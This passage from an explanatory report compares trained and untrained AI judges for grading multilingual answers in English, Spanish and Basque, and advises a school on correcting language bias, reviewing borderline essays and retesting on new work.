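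On Son and colleagues' test, the largest version chose the better answer 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the same model before training and 72% for GPT-4o. Training slightly lowered its accuracy on an English test, from 82% to 80%, and on a translated version of that test, from 81% to 80%. Much of the gain came from safety questions, language puzzles such as finding rhymes, and noticing answers that mix languages. The model was better at judging ordinary chat before training. A company that wants to catch a chatbot slipping into English would therefore benefit more from the training than a school that grades essays.

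The evaluator's score depended on how its training examples were produced. Pombal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English examples alone, and it scored 64.6% on Son and colleagues' test. Adding examples translated into three languages lowered the score to 62.8%, while adding examples that Claude wrote directly in those languages left it about the same, at 64.8%. Using directly written examples in five languages raised it to 66.2%. Pombal and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the model's written feedback outside English.

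Better choices between answers don't make single scores equal, as M-Prometheus's uneven averages in Zhou and colleagues' experiment showed.

Zubiaga and colleagues trained AI judges on 100,000 graded answers in English, Spanish and Basque, and tested them on unfamiliar work. Training on all three languages together, rather than training a separate judge for each, improved results in Spanish and Basque but worsened them in English. The correlation with reference scores rose from 0.72 to 0.77 in Basque and fell from 0.84 to 0.79 in English. The gap between Basque and English therefore narrowed partly because the judges got worse in English.

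For that test, as for the training data, an AI model wrote answers to match given scores, which then served as the reference scores. For a second test, people scored the answers. The table shows the correlations for a 70-billion-parameter judge based on a model adapted for Basque.

| Language | Familiar test, before training | Familiar test, after | Human-scored test, before | Human-scored test, after |
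|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Training made the judge better at the work it had practised on but worse at matching human scores. Another table in the paper gives lower starting correlations for the human-scored test, but they still fall in all three languages. With each round of training, the judge gave more answers the top score of 5. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters improved on both tests but still did much worse than the untrained larger one on the human-scored answers.

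GPT-5.2, with no special training, did better than any of these judges on the human-scored test, with correlations of 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. M-Prometheus had correlations of 0.34, 0.36 and 0.23. For a school without thousands of its own graded essays, a strong general model is probably the better choice. Training can still make sense for an organisation that has that many and can't send its data to an outside company. Zubiaga and colleagues needed a supercomputer to train their judges, but M-Prometheus is free to download.

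Correlation, like paired choices, doesn't reveal a uniform shift in one language's scores. Adding a point to every Basque answer's score would leave all the Basque figures in the table unchanged.

#### Human review

Human review is the only one of these corrections that can catch an error shared by every model, but it is expensive. A school can reduce the cost by reviewing only the essays whose result might change. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and Spanish scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1, including a bonus of 0.30 points. Essays scoring between 4.0 and 4.3, about 11% of the Spanish essays, pass only because of the bonus. Since the bonus in the worked example could be as high as 0.48, it would be safer to review essays scoring from 4.0 to 4.48, or about 17%. For 1,000 Spanish essays, at ten minutes per essay reviewed, that would take about 29 hours.

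This assumes that the Spanish scores are the wrong ones. If the judge is too strict in English, the school should review the English essays that narrowly failed. Until human grades show which scores are wrong, the school needs to review both groups.

Reviewing only borderline cases will also miss large errors, like the intact exercise that got a 5 in English and a 1 in Malayalam, so the school should add a random sample of essays from the rest of the scale. It could also have the judge grade a translation of each essay, and send the essay to a teacher if the two grades are far apart. The teacher should grade the essay before seeing the judge's grade.

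### Retesting on new work

A correction will nearly always look good on the essays used to design it. If the school subtracts 0.30 points from every Spanish score, the average difference on those 100 essays will be exactly zero. Zubiaga and colleagues' larger judge shows that a test on familiar work can hide problems. The school should therefore collect new essays and run the comparison again, including pass rates and written comments.

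The school should also decide beforehand how large a remaining gap it can accept. Suppose the new test finds a difference of 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.23. That result is good enough if the school had decided to tolerate a gap of up to 0.25 points, though it doesn't prove that the gap is gone. If the school will tolerate only 0.10, it needs more than 300 essays, because with fewer the margin of error alone would exceed 0.10.

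The school should test the evaluator again whenever the provider changes the model, even if the name stays the same. It should record which version it tested and when, and keep some essays in reserve for later tests. If the new model treats English and Spanish alike but the school keeps subtracting 0.30 points from Spanish scores, those scores will be 0.30 points too low.
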